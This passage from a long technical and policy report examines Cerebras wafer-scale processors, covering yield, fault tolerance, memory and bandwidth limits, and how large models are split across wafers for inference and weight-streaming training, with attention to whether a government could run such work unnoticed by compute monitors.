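Xie and colleagues also put the power modules at nearly four times the price in the table and include much more memory in their estimate.

Failed wafers account for $60,000 of the table's total, more than any other item. When a foundry finds a bad GPU die, it discards 1/72 of a wafer, before expensive memory is attached. If a wafer-scale processor fails after assembly, Cerebras loses the entire wafer, its share of the custom masks, and the work of packaging and testing. It can perhaps reuse some of the other parts because the stack isn't soldered together. Designers who join separately tested dies on a wafer-sized carrier, as Tesla did for Dojo, avoid much of this risk.

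### How many wafers end up in working machines

Claims of perfect yield go back at least to the previous generation, for which *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* reported 100 percent. Yield estimates for the WSE-3 range from 20 to nearly 100 percent, but they measure different things.

Xie and colleagues say that nearly 100 percent of the wafers from TSMC are good enough to assemble into a production server. That figure, which is consistent with the arithmetic above, counts wafers after Cerebras has routed around their defects. It covers only the foundry stage and excludes any later losses in Sunnyvale.

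The 40 percent in the table covers the wafer and its packaging together. The two figures are compatible if every wafer arrives in working order and Cerebras then loses three in five during assembly and testing. *CBRS* attributes the estimate to unnamed sources and adds that packaging yield is especially poor. The estimate is therefore second-hand hearsay, though it is not absurd for such an unusual assembly process.

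Later in 2026, after Cerebras had presented the CS-4, the newsletter Irrational Analysis came to accept, in *Cerebras Supernova 2026*, that all the wafers function and that Cerebras had solved the problem of defects. It still had doubts about parametric yield, the share of chips that reach the required clock speed without drawing too much power. It put the total yield, with all losses combined, at 20 percent.

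Nobody measured that 20 percent. The author chose it so that a spreadsheet model would match the profit margin Cerebras reports on hardware and a rumoured selling price. The May figures show how much such a result depends on the price. With $72,000 of supporting equipment, a 42 percent margin and $40,000 spent on each wafer whether or not it works, the yield for a selling price P is

yield = 40,000 / (0.58 × P − 72,000)

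Outsiders cannot work out the yield from the accounts without knowing the selling price. In the model, a price of $193,000 implies that every wafer works, $297,000 implies a yield of 40 percent, and $469,000 implies 20 percent. Leaving out a cost, such as the custom masks or a memory server with 6 TB, also makes the estimated yield too low. If Xie and colleagues are right that the parts cost at least $350,000, the same margin implies a selling price above $600,000, and the model's other inputs are wrong as well.

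The CS-4 is some evidence against a very low parametric yield. It runs essentially the same wafer as the CS-3 at twice the clock speed, which suggests that power and cooling limited the CS-3 more than slow transistors did. Irrational Analysis agrees and thinks parametric yield must have improved a lot. However, Cerebras could be reserving its best wafers for the CS-4.

The cause of the losses matters more to a government than to Cerebras. A wafer that misses its speed target can't be sold at full price, but a secret project could still run it more slowly. A wafer that cracks during assembly is useless. If the losses are mainly missed speed targets, as the newsletter later argues, a government would lose far fewer wafers than the 20 percent figure implies. If they come mainly from assembly, as it argued earlier, a government new to the process would probably lose more than Cerebras does.

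How a wafer-scale processor compares with ordinary chips also depends on yield, because foundries lose many H100 dies too. *CBRS* puts the usual yield of large GPU dies at 30 to 60 percent once production is stable. The table shows how many wafers TSMC would have to process into WSE-3s to match one wafer of H100s.

| Share of H100 dies that work | Dense petaflops from one H100 wafer | WSE-3 wafers needed, if nearly all succeed | WSE-3 wafers needed, if 40% succeed |
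|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 43 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 72 | 4.6 | 11.5 |

The middle row with nearly all wafers succeeding is a reasonable starting point, because Nvidia's spare cores should keep the H100 towards the upper end of the range. That gives a ratio of about three wafers to one. The last column is biased against Cerebras because it includes packaging losses for the WSE-3 but not for the H100. At the CS-4's clock speed, every figure in the last two columns falls by half.

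### Faults that appear in use

Cores also fail after a system goes into service. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* describes a "fail-in-place" architecture that shuts down a faulty part and routes around it, so the wafer does not have to be replaced. The page gives no failure rates.

Lal's rules can again be used to estimate how many dead cores a wafer can tolerate. If n cores have died at random places on the wafer, the expected number of neighbouring dead pairs is about n²/970,000. A new wafer starts with about 46 dead cores and would need about 800 to have an even chance of an unbridgeable pair. At a loss of one core a day, it would reach that point in about two years. Faults that spread from one core to the next would produce such a pair much sooner.

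Spare cores don't help with faults elsewhere in the machine. Each of the 84 power modules supplies one field, a block of more than 11,000 cores. Links that skip one core at a time can't bridge a gap that large, so a dead module would presumably stop the machine until a technician replaced it. The pumps are another weak point. Losing one wafer would affect an operator with a few dozen of them far more than losing one GPU would affect an operator with thousands.

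Some faulty cores keep running and occasionally return a wrong number without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. This is a particular problem in training, because a wrong number can pass into the gradients and then the weights, which every later step builds on. Tesla's engineers have published work on finding such cores in Dojo. One general method is to run the same calculation on many cores and compare the answers, which is easy when the cores are all alike. Cores that fail only with certain numbers or at certain temperatures are harder to catch, and testing takes time away from training.

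Once a test has identified a bad core, a spare can take its place, but this does not repair the model. The developers have to go back to a copy of the weights saved before the core began to fail, if they can tell when that was.

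## How much memory a wafer holds and how a large model is divided among wafers

A WSE-3 has 44 GB of memory available to programs. The largest open models need more than a terabyte for their weights alone, so operators have to split each one across dozens of wafers. The number of wafers depends on how much each one holds and how fast data can move between them, and Cerebras has struggled to improve either. Both limits are clearest in inference, which is now the main reason customers want wafers, while Cerebras handles training differently.

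### Why capacity has stopped growing

The WSE-3's 44 GB of SRAM takes about 2.1 trillion transistors at six per bit, roughly half of the chip's 4 trillion. The last move to a finer process added only 4 GB, because most of the new transistors went into arithmetic circuits. The Next Platform reports that engineers widened each core's arithmetic unit to handle eight 16-bit numbers at a time instead of four.

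Finer processes will not add much memory to a wafer. SRAM cells used to shrink along with everything else on a chip, but they have nearly stopped shrinking. According to Xie and colleagues, TSMC's most common three-nanometre process makes SRAM cells no smaller than its five-nanometre process does, and they expect the same at two nanometres and beyond. A bigger wafer would hold more, but around 2014 the industry gave up on 450-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of 300-millimetre ones.

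The remaining option is to replace some cores with memory. If Cerebras gave SRAM three-quarters of the wafer instead of half, capacity would rise to about 66 GB and the area for arithmetic would fall by half. A wafer containing only SRAM would hold about 88 GB, less than a third of what eight HBM3E stacks hold. Cerebras will face this choice again with the CS-4's successor, due in summer 2027 according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours*, because the planned stacked DRAM will come only after that system.

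Programs can't use the 44 GB as one pool, because each core has only 48 kilobytes of its own and must get everything else as messages across the grid. He, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *WaferLLM* that reaching a distant core can take up to 1,000 times as long as reading local memory. They wrote an inference system for the 40 GB WSE-2 that divides each matrix along both directions of the grid to keep most messages short. New KV cache entries would otherwise collect on a few cores while others had free memory, so the software keeps moving entries between cores to balance the load. They ran whole models of 8 and 13 billion weights, which take 16 and 26 GB at two bytes per weight, but only some of the layers of models with 34 to 72 billion weights.

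### Why data leaves the wafer slowly

A CS-3 connects to the outside world through twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet links, which together carry 150 GB/s. An Nvidia Blackwell GPU, though much smaller, exchanges data with its neighbours at 900 GB/s. Xie and colleagues calculate that Nvidia gets 130 times as much bandwidth per millimetre of chip edge. The CS-3's cores can read all 44 GB of the wafer's memory in about two microseconds, but refilling it from outside takes 0.3 seconds.

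The cause is the requirement that all 84 fields on the wafer be identical. Chips send data out through high-speed transceivers, which designers place near the edge. A transceiver added to one field appears in all 84, and the copies in the interior have no route off the wafer. Only 38 of the fields' 336 sides face the wafer's edge.

Xie and colleagues estimate that a transceiver takes up 1 to 3 square millimetres. If designers placed three 100-gigabit transceivers along every side of every field, the wafer would have 1,008 of them, covering 2 to 7 percent of its area. The 114 facing outwards would deliver about 1.4 TB/s, nine times the CS-3's rate, and the rest would be wasted. By this estimate the waste looks acceptable, since Cerebras already gives up 7 percent of its cores as spares.

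The damage to the rest of the wafer may be the bigger obstacle. Each transceiver leaves a hole in the grid of cores that messages have to go around. Its analogue circuits also disturb nearby digital logic, so the transceiver needs an empty zone around it. Xie and colleagues think that enough of these detours would defeat the purpose of building on a whole wafer. A government designing its own wafer for training might still accept some of them.

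The CS-4's faster clock raises the rate to 300 GB/s. Delay also matters, and Xie and colleagues report in their August article on the CS-4 that a message between wafers now takes 3 microseconds through the network switches, down from 5, and 2 microseconds over a direct link.

For the longer term, Cerebras is working with the optics company Ranovus on a second wafer of optical links. Engineers would attach it to the processor by hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon face to face through copper contacts. Data could then leave through the processor's surface instead of its edges. Heat could be a problem, because optical parts tolerate only a narrow range of temperatures and these would sit directly against a hot wafer. Cerebras says it wants the links for scientific computing and doesn't need them for inference.

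### Keeping the weights still

An operator whose model is too big for one wafer could keep the weights in outside memory and send them in as needed. For inference this is hopeless. The 140 GB of weights in Llama 3 70B would take 0.93 seconds to arrive at the CS-3's rate, so a single user would get about one token per second, even fewer than the four that ordinary DDR would allow. (Training does far more arithmetic with each weight it fetches, and there Cerebras does stream the weights in.)

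GPU operators usually split each layer across several chips, which must then exchange partial results at every layer. Xie and colleagues rule this out for a wafer with so little off-wafer bandwidth. That leaves pipeline parallelism, in which each wafer permanently holds a few consecutive layers and only activations travel between wafers.

Activations are small. Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, represents each token by 7,168 numbers between layers, according to the SGLang inference project. At two bytes per number, that is about 14 kilobytes, which a CS-3 can send in a tenth of a microsecond. K3 also passes forward the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, which could multiply the amount several times, but the transfer would still take less time than the network delay.

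Most large models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, the experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 at a time. Cerebras puts all of a layer's experts on the same wafer, as VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* describes, so the routing runs at SRAM speed. This works as long as a layer fits on a wafer. At four bits per weight, a wafer holds up to 88 billion weights, and a K3 layer has about 30 billion.

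With a single request in the pipeline, only one wafer would be busy at a time. Operators avoid this by having each wafer work on a different request. A pipeline of N stages therefore needs at least N requests, or small groups of requests, in progress at once to keep every wafer busy. Each request has its own KV cache, which shares the SRAM with the weights.

Cerebras runs Llama 3 70B on four wafers with 176 GB of memory between them, which leaves 36 GB for caches after the weights are stored. At two bytes per number, that is enough for 27 conversations of 4,000 tokens, but not for a single conversation of 128,000 tokens, which needs 42.9 GB.

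### Kimi K3 on 59 wafers

Newer models compress the cache or avoid most of it, which makes wafers more practical. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026), a post on the company's blog, uses K3 as its example, running on the faster-clocked wafer of the CS-4. K3 has 93 layers of two kinds. In 24 of them, which Chieng calls "dense", each new token attends to every earlier one, so the layer stores keys and values for the whole conversation. The other 69 use linear attention, which condenses the earlier tokens into a record that stays the same size as the conversation grows, as LMSYS (2026) confirms. Each request has its own record.

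The calculation goes as follows:

1. Three trillion weights at four bits each take 1.5 TB.
2. Divided among 93 layers, that is about 16 GB per layer.
3. Two linear-attention layers fit on one wafer (32 of 44 GB), so 69 layers need 35 wafers.
4. Each full-attention layer gets a wafer to itself, to leave room for the cache, so 24 layers need 24 wafers.
5. The total is 35 + 24 = 59 wafers.

K3's exact size is 2.8 trillion weights, which reduces a layer to 15 GB. The number of layers that fit on a wafer doesn't change, because three layers would still take 45 GB.

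The order of the layers may change the number of wafers needed. SGLang describes one full-attention layer for every three linear ones. If the layers alternate in that pattern, the linear layers come in groups of three, which leaves one unpaired in each group. An operator could give that layer its own wafer, which raises the total to 70, or pair it with a layer from another part of the model. Either way, each token would make about 70 hops between wafers, which take 0.14 milliseconds at 2 microseconds each. Chieng promises 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second, which allows 0.5 to 1 millisecond per token, so the hops would take up 14 to 28 percent of that time. Cerebras divides models more finely in production, so the real layout will differ.

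The KV cache limits how many requests can be in progress at once. Each full-attention wafer has 44 − 16 = 28 GB left for it, and the amount each request needs depends on how far the model compresses its cache. K3 uses the same kind of compressed attention as DeepSeek V3, which stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. If K3 stores as many, at the one byte per number that Chieng assumes, a request of 256,000 tokens takes 147 MB per layer and about 190 requests fit, or roughly three for each of the 59 wafers. At K3's maximum length of a million tokens, only 48 fit, too few to keep every wafer busy.

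Fifty-nine wafers fill 20 CS-4 racks and draw about 2.6 megawatts. A foundry usually makes wafers in batches of 25, so 59 wafers take fewer than three batches. Even if only 40 percent of the wafers ended up in working machines, six batches would be enough to run one of the largest open models. An inspector looking for a production line on the scale of Nvidia's could therefore miss one that makes enough wafers for such a model.

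### The same money spent on HBM

In a similar estimate, Xie and colleagues find that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, needs at least about 20 systems for conversations of up to a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Forty systems would cost over $20 million and draw about a megawatt. The lower figure evidently assumes four-bit weights, which would take 0.8 TB and fill 18 wafers, leaving little room for anything else. The power figure matches 40 CS-3s at 25 kilowatts each, and the same number of wafers in CS-4s would draw about 1.7 megawatts.

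An earlier comparison by Xie and colleagues found that the price of 24 CS-3s would buy five racks of Nvidia's GB300, each with 20 TB of HBM. The table compares how much memory the same money buys, assuming that a wafer in a CS-4 costs about as much as one in a CS-3, as the August article expects.

| | CS-3 | CS-4 | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast memory per rack | 88 GB | 132 GB | 20 TB |
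| Racks needed to hold DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights | 10 | 7 | 1, about 4 percent full |
| Fast memory for the price of 24 CS-3s | 1.06 TB | about 1.06 TB | 100 TB |

For the same money, GPU racks with HBM provide nearly 100 times as much memory as wafer-scale systems. Per rack, they hold about 150 times as much as the CS-4. Most of the extra memory goes to KV cache, so the GPU racks can serve far more users at once, with longer conversations.

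The wafer's advantage is speed for each user. When one user waits for one token at a time, the processor does only about two operations per byte it reads. By the roofline model, a WSE-3's memory is then fast enough to keep all 15.6 petaflops of its arithmetic busy, while a GPU with eight HBM4 stacks can use only about 45 teraflops. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second per user on frontier models, compared with a realistic 100 for Blackwell GPUs. Some customers gladly pay for that speed, but a government running a model in secret would have to pay for it even if it had no use for fast answers.

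### What runs on wafers in late 2026

In March 2024, The Next Platform reported that Cerebras sold its machines only for training, except to some unnamed government agencies, and had turned to Qualcomm's chips to offer its customers inference. By May 2026, Cerebras was running a public inference service, but its largest model in regular production had 120 billion weights and its largest in preview had 355 billion. Xie and colleagues concluded at the time that wafers could economically serve only fairly small models.

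Cerebras has since served much larger models, though the economics are less clear. According to VentureBeat, it runs the trillion-weight Kimi K2.6 on a cluster of about 20 CS-3s. The weights are four-bit numbers and take up 0.5 TB, a little over half of the cluster's SRAM. Cerebras (2026) also lists DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 Coder 480B among the models it runs for business customers on dedicated machines.

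OpenAI is Cerebras's most important customer and has agreed to take 750 megawatts of its capacity through 2028. The first model OpenAI put on wafers, in February 2026, was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which Xie and colleagues describe as a version of OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model trained on the output of the full GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, was running on Cerebras hardware for a small group of customers at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the standard speed.

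Cerebras says that this is the full model, with the same weights and numerical precision as on GPUs, and that it splits the model at layer boundaries across several CS-3s. Neither company's announcement gives the number of weights or wafers. There is also some doubt about the context length. Xie and colleagues expected OpenAI to limit Sol to 256,000 tokens on wafers, instead of a million, to save cache space. A week later Cerebras wrote that the context settings were the same as on the standard service. Even with a shorter limit, this deployment would be the best evidence so far that a frontier model can run on processors without HBM.

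OpenAI has since used GPUs for the same kind of service. On 29 September it extended Ultrafast to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, at up to 350 tokens per second, as Exame's *OpenAI lança GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026) reports. Harris (2026) writes in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that Astra's version runs on Blackwell GPUs. The research firm SemiAnalysis said the same of GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Cerebras stock hits post-IPO low, tumbling 20% for the week*, which appears to reprint an American news report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Cerebras was still a close partner, which does not contradict SemiAnalysis's claim.

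A shortage of machines explains at least part of the switch. In November, Cerebras's chief executive told analysts that the company had lacked the capacity to roll out Ultrafast broadly (CNA, *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*). He also said that the company's cloud now uses AMD's GPUs to process prompts, so even Cerebras's own service no longer avoids HBM completely. The models' size may also have played a part, since each copy of a bigger model needs more wafers.

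All of these deployments run models that have already been trained. OpenAI described the wafers as a low-latency inference system when it signed its contract, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips* notes that they will not replace Nvidia's hardware in training. Training K3 with the usual 16 bytes per weight would require about 45 TB, as much as the SRAM of 1,000 wafers, before counting activations. Cerebras can instead keep this training state in ordinary DRAM outside the wafer.

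## Training with the model's weights kept outside the wafer

Sending Llama 3 70B's weights to a CS-3 takes 0.93 seconds, far too long to wait for each generated token. In training, one transfer can be used for a hundred thousand tokens, because the whole text is already available and the machine can process it in parallel. Cerebras designed its training method, weight streaming, to take advantage of this. Ordinary servers store the weights and send them to the wafer one layer at a time, while the wafer's 44 GB of memory holds activations.

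With this method, the number of wafers also doesn't depend on the size of the model. If the wafers had to hold the training state, Kimi K3 would need at least 1,000 of them. With weight streaming, a single wafer can in principle train a model of any size, though very slowly, and the developer adds wafers only to speed up training.

### One training step

Cerebras uses two pieces of supporting equipment. MemoryX is a group of servers that store the training state, and SwarmX is the network between those servers and the wafers. Hall, Schreiber and Lie, in *Training Giant Neural Networks Using Weight Streaming on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Systems*, a white paper from 2021, describe how they work together. In each step, the machines process one batch of text and then correct every weight once:

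1. Each wafer receives a different share of the batch.
2. MemoryX sends out the first layer's weights as 16-bit numbers. SwarmX copies them, so that every wafer gets the same ones.
3. Each wafer multiplies the weights by its own activations as they arrive, then discards the weights and keeps the resulting activations.
4. MemoryX sends the second layer's weights, and so on to the last layer.
5. The order reverses. MemoryX sends the last layer's weights again, then those of the layer before it, and the wafers use them with the stored activations to calculate gradients.
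6. The wafers send the gradients out as 32-bit numbers. SwarmX adds them together on the way, so MemoryX receives a single set.
7. The processors in MemoryX run the optimizer and update the weights.

Weights arrive on the wafer one row of a matrix at a time. Each weight goes to the column of cores that holds the matching activations. Every core in the column multiplies the weight by the matching activation for each of its tokens and adds the products to running totals. At the end of the row, the cores pass their totals around a ring to add them up. A core therefore never has to store a block of weights, which suits cores with only 48 kilobytes of memory each.

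MemoryX starts sending each layer before the wafers have finished the previous one, so network delay mostly doesn't matter. The delay is hardest to hide between training steps, because the gradients for the first layer come back last and the next step needs that layer first. The wafers calculate those gradients in the same order as MemoryX sends the weights, so it can send the first updated rows while the remaining gradients are still arriving.

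All the wafers run the same program on different text, an arrangement called data parallelism. GPU developers use it too, but for large models they must also divide the layers among many chips, which takes a lot of engineering.

### Ordinary servers with ordinary memory

*Inside the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Cluster* (Lie, 2023) describes two kinds of supporting server, MemoryX and SwarmX. Each MemoryX server has a 32-core processor, between 128 GB and 1 TB of DRAM, up to 500 TB of flash storage and two 100-gigabit Ethernet ports. Cerebras pairs one CS-2 with twelve of them. A SwarmX server has a similar processor and six Ethernet ports. It passes data between one machine above it and four below, leaving one port spare. A cluster of 64 CS-2s needs 252 SwarmX servers, or about four per wafer. That matches twelve separate trees of 21 servers, one tree for each of a CS-2's twelve links.

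Weight streaming avoids HBM but still needs DRAM. That DRAM can be slow because the wafer's link is slower still. A CS-3 takes in at most 150 GB/s, about a quarter of what a single server with 12 channels of DDR5 can read. Updating the weights takes several times more memory traffic than sending them to the wafer, so Cerebras spreads the work over multiple servers.

James (2021) writes in *Scaling Up and Out* that MemoryX combines DRAM and flash. Flash can't replace the DRAM completely because it wears out after some thousands of rewrites, and a long training run may update every weight tens of thousands of times. It is better suited to storing training text and saved copies of the model. Lie's list includes MemoryX servers with no flash.

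The amount of DRAM needed depends on the model, not the number of wafers, because all the wafers share one copy of the weights. Hall and colleagues allow 20 bytes per weight: four each for the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's two averages, plus four for a compressed working copy that leaves out zeros. K3 would therefore need 56 TB. Cerebras already supplies 6 TB of DDR5 with every CS-3 for inference, so ten servers with that much memory would be enough. An inspector monitoring HBM plants would not detect this memory, and 56 TB is a small order for a data centre.

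### How the link limits training speed

Hall and colleagues give three formulas for planning a run. For a model with P weights, D tokens of training text, B tokens per batch and a target time T:

operations = 6 × P × D

memory = 20 bytes × P

bandwidth in each direction = 4 bytes × P × (D / B) / T

The 6 comes from using each weight three times per token, once in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, with a multiplication and an addition each time. D / B is the number of steps. Each step sends every weight to the wafer twice, at two bytes each time, and sends its gradient back once, at four bytes.

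The main example is GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI published in 2020. Its training used about 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, which works out to about 94,000 steps and 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The training needs 3.5 TB of memory. To finish in a week, each wafer would need 108 GB/s in each direction, which is within the 150 GB/s its link carries.

Traffic peaks above that average in both directions. Gradients leave only during the backward pass, which has two-thirds of the arithmetic, and half of the incoming weights have to arrive during the forward pass, which has the other third. Both peaks are 1.5 times the average, or 163 GB/s, so a week is slightly too short.

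There is a simpler way to express the limit. In the forward pass, a wafer receives two bytes per weight and performs two operations with that weight for every token. In the backward pass, it sends out four bytes and performs four operations. Either way it does one operation per token for each byte crossing its link. If F is its dense throughput and W its off-wafer bandwidth, the link keeps up only when

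tokens per wafer in each step ≥ F / W

Dividing the CS-2's throughput by its link bandwidth (7.5 × 10¹⁵ / 1.5 × 10¹¹) gives 50,000 tokens. The CS-3 has about twice the throughput and the same link bandwidth, which gives 104,000. The CS-4 doubles both, so the figure stays at 104,000.

P no longer appears in the formula, which supports Cerebras's claim that the method works for a model of any size. But GPT-3's batch of 3.2 million tokens would keep only 64 CS-2s or 31 CS-3s busy. Adding more would not shorten the run below about 7.6 days (3.8 on CS-4s), because each wafer would spend part of its time waiting for weights. A developer can enlarge the batch to use more wafers, but past a certain size extra text barely improves each correction to the weights. Real programs run below peak speed, so they could keep somewhat more wafers busy than these figures suggest.

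Activations also take up room. Hall and colleagues calculate that GPT-3's batch produces 7.5 TB of them, counting one set per layer. That is about 2.3 MB per token, so a CS-3 can hold activations for about 19,000 tokens, but it needs 104,000 to stay busy. The 2021 design kept all activations on the wafer. According to a footnote in Cerebras' *MoE at Scale* (2025), the company now moves them to the memory servers whenever the wafer isn't using them.

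Moving activations off the wafer puts more traffic on the link that brings in the weights. For GPT-3 the link can just handle both, because it carries data in both directions at once, so the activations can leave while the weights come in. But the link is then busy for most of the step, and training usually stores more than one set of activations per layer. The alternative is to discard some activations and recompute them, which takes extra arithmetic.

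### Mixtures of experts make it worse

K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, but MemoryX has to send all 896 because different tokens need different experts. Each expert sees only one token in 56. To keep the wafer busy in the expert layers, each CS-3 would need 56 times as much text, or about 5.8 million tokens per step, which is more than GPT-3's entire batch.

Cerebras measured the effect on one CS-3 with a version of Qwen3 that has 128 experts and uses eight per token, so about 3 billion of its weights are active at a time. The model ran at about half the speed of an ordinary model with the same number of active weights. When Cerebras changed it to use a single, larger expert per token, the speed fell by 86 percent.

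Cerebras's remedy, batch tiling on attention, uses different batch sizes for different parts of each layer. Memory for activations limits the attention part, so the wafer processes it in several small groups of text, then joins the groups into one large batch for the experts. In the company's tests, this restored the speed almost to that of the ordinary model.

The remedy gives each wafer more text per step, so fewer wafers can share a batch of useful size. Cerebras tested it on a single machine, where this drawback could not appear. The company also suggests dividing the experts among several wafers, but tokens would then have to travel between wafers in every layer, which weight streaming was meant to avoid.

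### What Cerebras claims and what it has trained

Cerebras claimed that the CS-2 could train models of up to 120 trillion weights and, in Lie's presentation, that speed would rise almost in proportion to the number of machines, up to 192. For the CS-3 it advertises models of up to 24 trillion weights, 1.2 petabytes of memory and clusters of up to 2,048 systems. The claimed model size is one-fifth of the CS-2's but the memory is half, so Cerebras now allows about 50 bytes per weight instead of 20.

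The models that developers have finished training on wafers are much smaller. The first large set was *Cerebras-GPT*, seven models that Cerebras released in March 2023, the largest with 13 billion weights (*Cerebras-GPT*, 2023). Cerebras trained them on 16 CS-2s in what Lie calls "just weeks". It describes the models as compute-optimal, which conventionally means about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. On that assumption, training the whole set took about 2.7 × 10²² operations. At the 120 petaflops that Lie gives as the cluster's dense speed, this would take less than three days. Some of the weeks may have gone into tests and repeated runs, but the machines probably ran well below their peak speed.

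Later in 2023 Cerebras trained BTLM, a model with 3 billion weights, on Condor Galaxy 1, a cluster of 64 CS-2s. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a study of the order in which to feed text to a model, used the second such cluster and reports that speed rises in proportion to the number of machines, up to 64 per job.

The largest completed training run on the public record appears to be that of Jais 2, an Arabic and English model with 70 billion weights. Cerebras developed it with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the company Inception. According to *Jais 2* (2026), the team trained it from scratch on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and 1.6 trillion of other text, using up to 64 CS-2s. If the team used each token once, training took about 9 × 10²³ operations, three times as many as for GPT-3. That would take 64 CS-2s 22 days at peak speed, or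 about two months at a third of peak. Cerebras also runs the finished model on wafers, at up to 2,000 tokens per second.

| | Claimed for the CS-2 | Claimed for the CS-3 | Jais 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 120 trillion | 24 trillion | 70 billion |
| Memory for training state | 2.4 PB | 1.2 PB | About 1.4 TB, at 20 bytes per weight |
| Systems | 192 | 2,048 | Up to 64 |

Jais 2 is good evidence that a developer can train a useful model without HBM, though it has about 1/340 of the weights that Cerebras claims a CS-3 cluster can handle, and it isn't a mixture of experts. Training it took nearly 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, so a similar run on somewhat more text would exceed that limit.

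The same university's K2 models don't add to this record, at least in the version whose hardware is documented. *K2-V2* (2025) describes training the model on Nvidia H200 GPUs and dividing it so that each GPU's HBM could hold its share of the weights, gradients, optimizer state and activations.

In December 2024 Cerebras announced that it had trained a trillion-weight model on a single CS-3 with Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. This cannot have been a full training run. At 15.6 petaflops, one CS-3 would take about 12 years to train a dense trillion-weight model on one trillion tokens, and a model of that size normally needs many times more text. The exercise supports the claim about capacity, since it showed that one machine can hold such a model and carry out training steps. It did not show whether a cluster could finish the training in a reasonable time.

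### The case against the investment

The newsletter Irrational Analysis calls MemoryX and SwarmX useless. As *CBRS* summarises the argument, the wafer's link is so slow that no amount of equipment on the other side can help, and the AMD processors and DRAM in those servers only reduced Cerebras's profit margins. Cerebras promoted the two products for years and still lost the training market. The newsletter's writer planned to buy Cerebras shares, so he had no obvious reason to disparage the company. The Stratechery commentary *The Inference Shift* is milder. It accepts that Cerebras's chips can train models but finds the networking between them unconvincing, and says much of their computing capacity and memory would sit idle.

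Cerebras doesn't seem to have answered these critics directly. Its best argument is from 2021, when Hall and colleagues pointed out that data-parallel training has to exchange a gradient for every weight in every step, wherever the weights are stored. Weight streaming therefore adds no traffic beyond what data-parallel training already needs.

GPUs have more network bandwidth relative to their arithmetic than a CS-3 does. Each GPU in the K2-V2 cluster has its own 400-gigabit network connection, which carries 50 GB/s, and performs about one petaflop of dense arithmetic. By the formula above, it needs about 20,000 tokens per step, a fifth of what a CS-3 needs. GPUs in the same server also exchange data over much faster links, so they can split a layer so that each handles only part of its weights.

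Cerebras says inference needs no more off-wafer bandwidth, but training might. The CS-4's faster link doesn't settle the question, because the wafer's arithmetic sped up by the same factor. Irrational Analysis welcomed the faster link in August but thought it was probably still the bottleneck.

Cerebras originally hoped to reduce traffic on the link with weight sparsity, which means training a model with mostly zero weights. MemoryX would not send the zeros, and the cores would skip them. With 90 percent zeros, a wafer would do about a tenth of the arithmetic and send a tenth of the gradients. Hall and colleagues projected on this basis that Cerebras could train a model the size of GPT-3 in a day. James expected a trillion-weight model to take a few days, and a 100-trillion-weight model, with about as many weights as the human brain has synapses, to take a year on 1,000 machines.

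These were projections, and Irrational Analysis considers the feature a waste of silicon. Its objection, according to *CBRS*, is that sparse weights help only if a developer trains the model that way from the start, which nobody does. That may be an overstatement, since researchers have tried it, but no leading developer is known to train its main models this way. Mixtures of experts don't count as sparse in this sense, because the weights inside each expert are not zeros and MemoryX still has to send them.

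Most of this criticism concerns Cerebras as a business. A company choosing between wafers and GPUs has good reason to prefer GPUs for training. But a government that cannot get HBM without alerting inspectors does not have that choice, and it can easily buy the servers that weight streaming requires. The criticism that matters to such a government is that only a limited number of wafers can work on one model at full speed.

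### From training to inference

Lie's 2023 presentation covered only training. At the time Cerebras depended on G42, an Emirati technology company that provided at least 90 percent of Cerebras's revenue over two years, according to *CBRS*. Cerebras turned to Qualcomm's chips for inference in March 2024, but in August it dropped that arrangement and began running trained models on its own wafers.

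The change is visible in the company's slides for the Hot Chips conference that summer, which described the CS-3 cluster as designed from end to end for large-scale training and then added, "But also designed for inference" (Cerebras, 2024). The same slides listed Condor Galaxy clusters up to number nine. Including the first, these would have had about 60 sparse exaflops in total, or roughly 7.5 dense, equivalent to 7,500 H100s. That would have been a respectable training cluster in 2024, but much smaller than the largest.

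Inference suited the hardware much better, and OpenAI signed its contract with Cerebras in December 2025. Patel and Singh put the contract's value at more than $10 billion, and Xie and colleagues attribute essentially all of Cerebras's $24.6 billion order backlog to OpenAI. The CS-4 continues the focus on inference. Xie and colleagues describe its role as generating tokens, while GPUs or other chips with HBM process the prompts.

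Cerebras hasn't abandoned training. It published its guide to training mixtures of experts in September 2025 and helped develop Jais 2. But its engineers now have less commercial reason to improve the training software, so a government that wanted to train on wafers would probably have to do much of that work itself.

Xie and colleagues expect Cerebras to ship about ten times as many systems by 2028 as it had shipped in total up to May 2026, nearly all of them for inference. A CS-4 contains the same wafer design that Cerebras built for training, and the parts it lacks for training are ordinary servers, Ethernet switches and software. An agreement that exempted inference machines from monitoring would leave most wafer-scale processors unmonitored.

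## Estimating a frontier training run on wafer-scale processors

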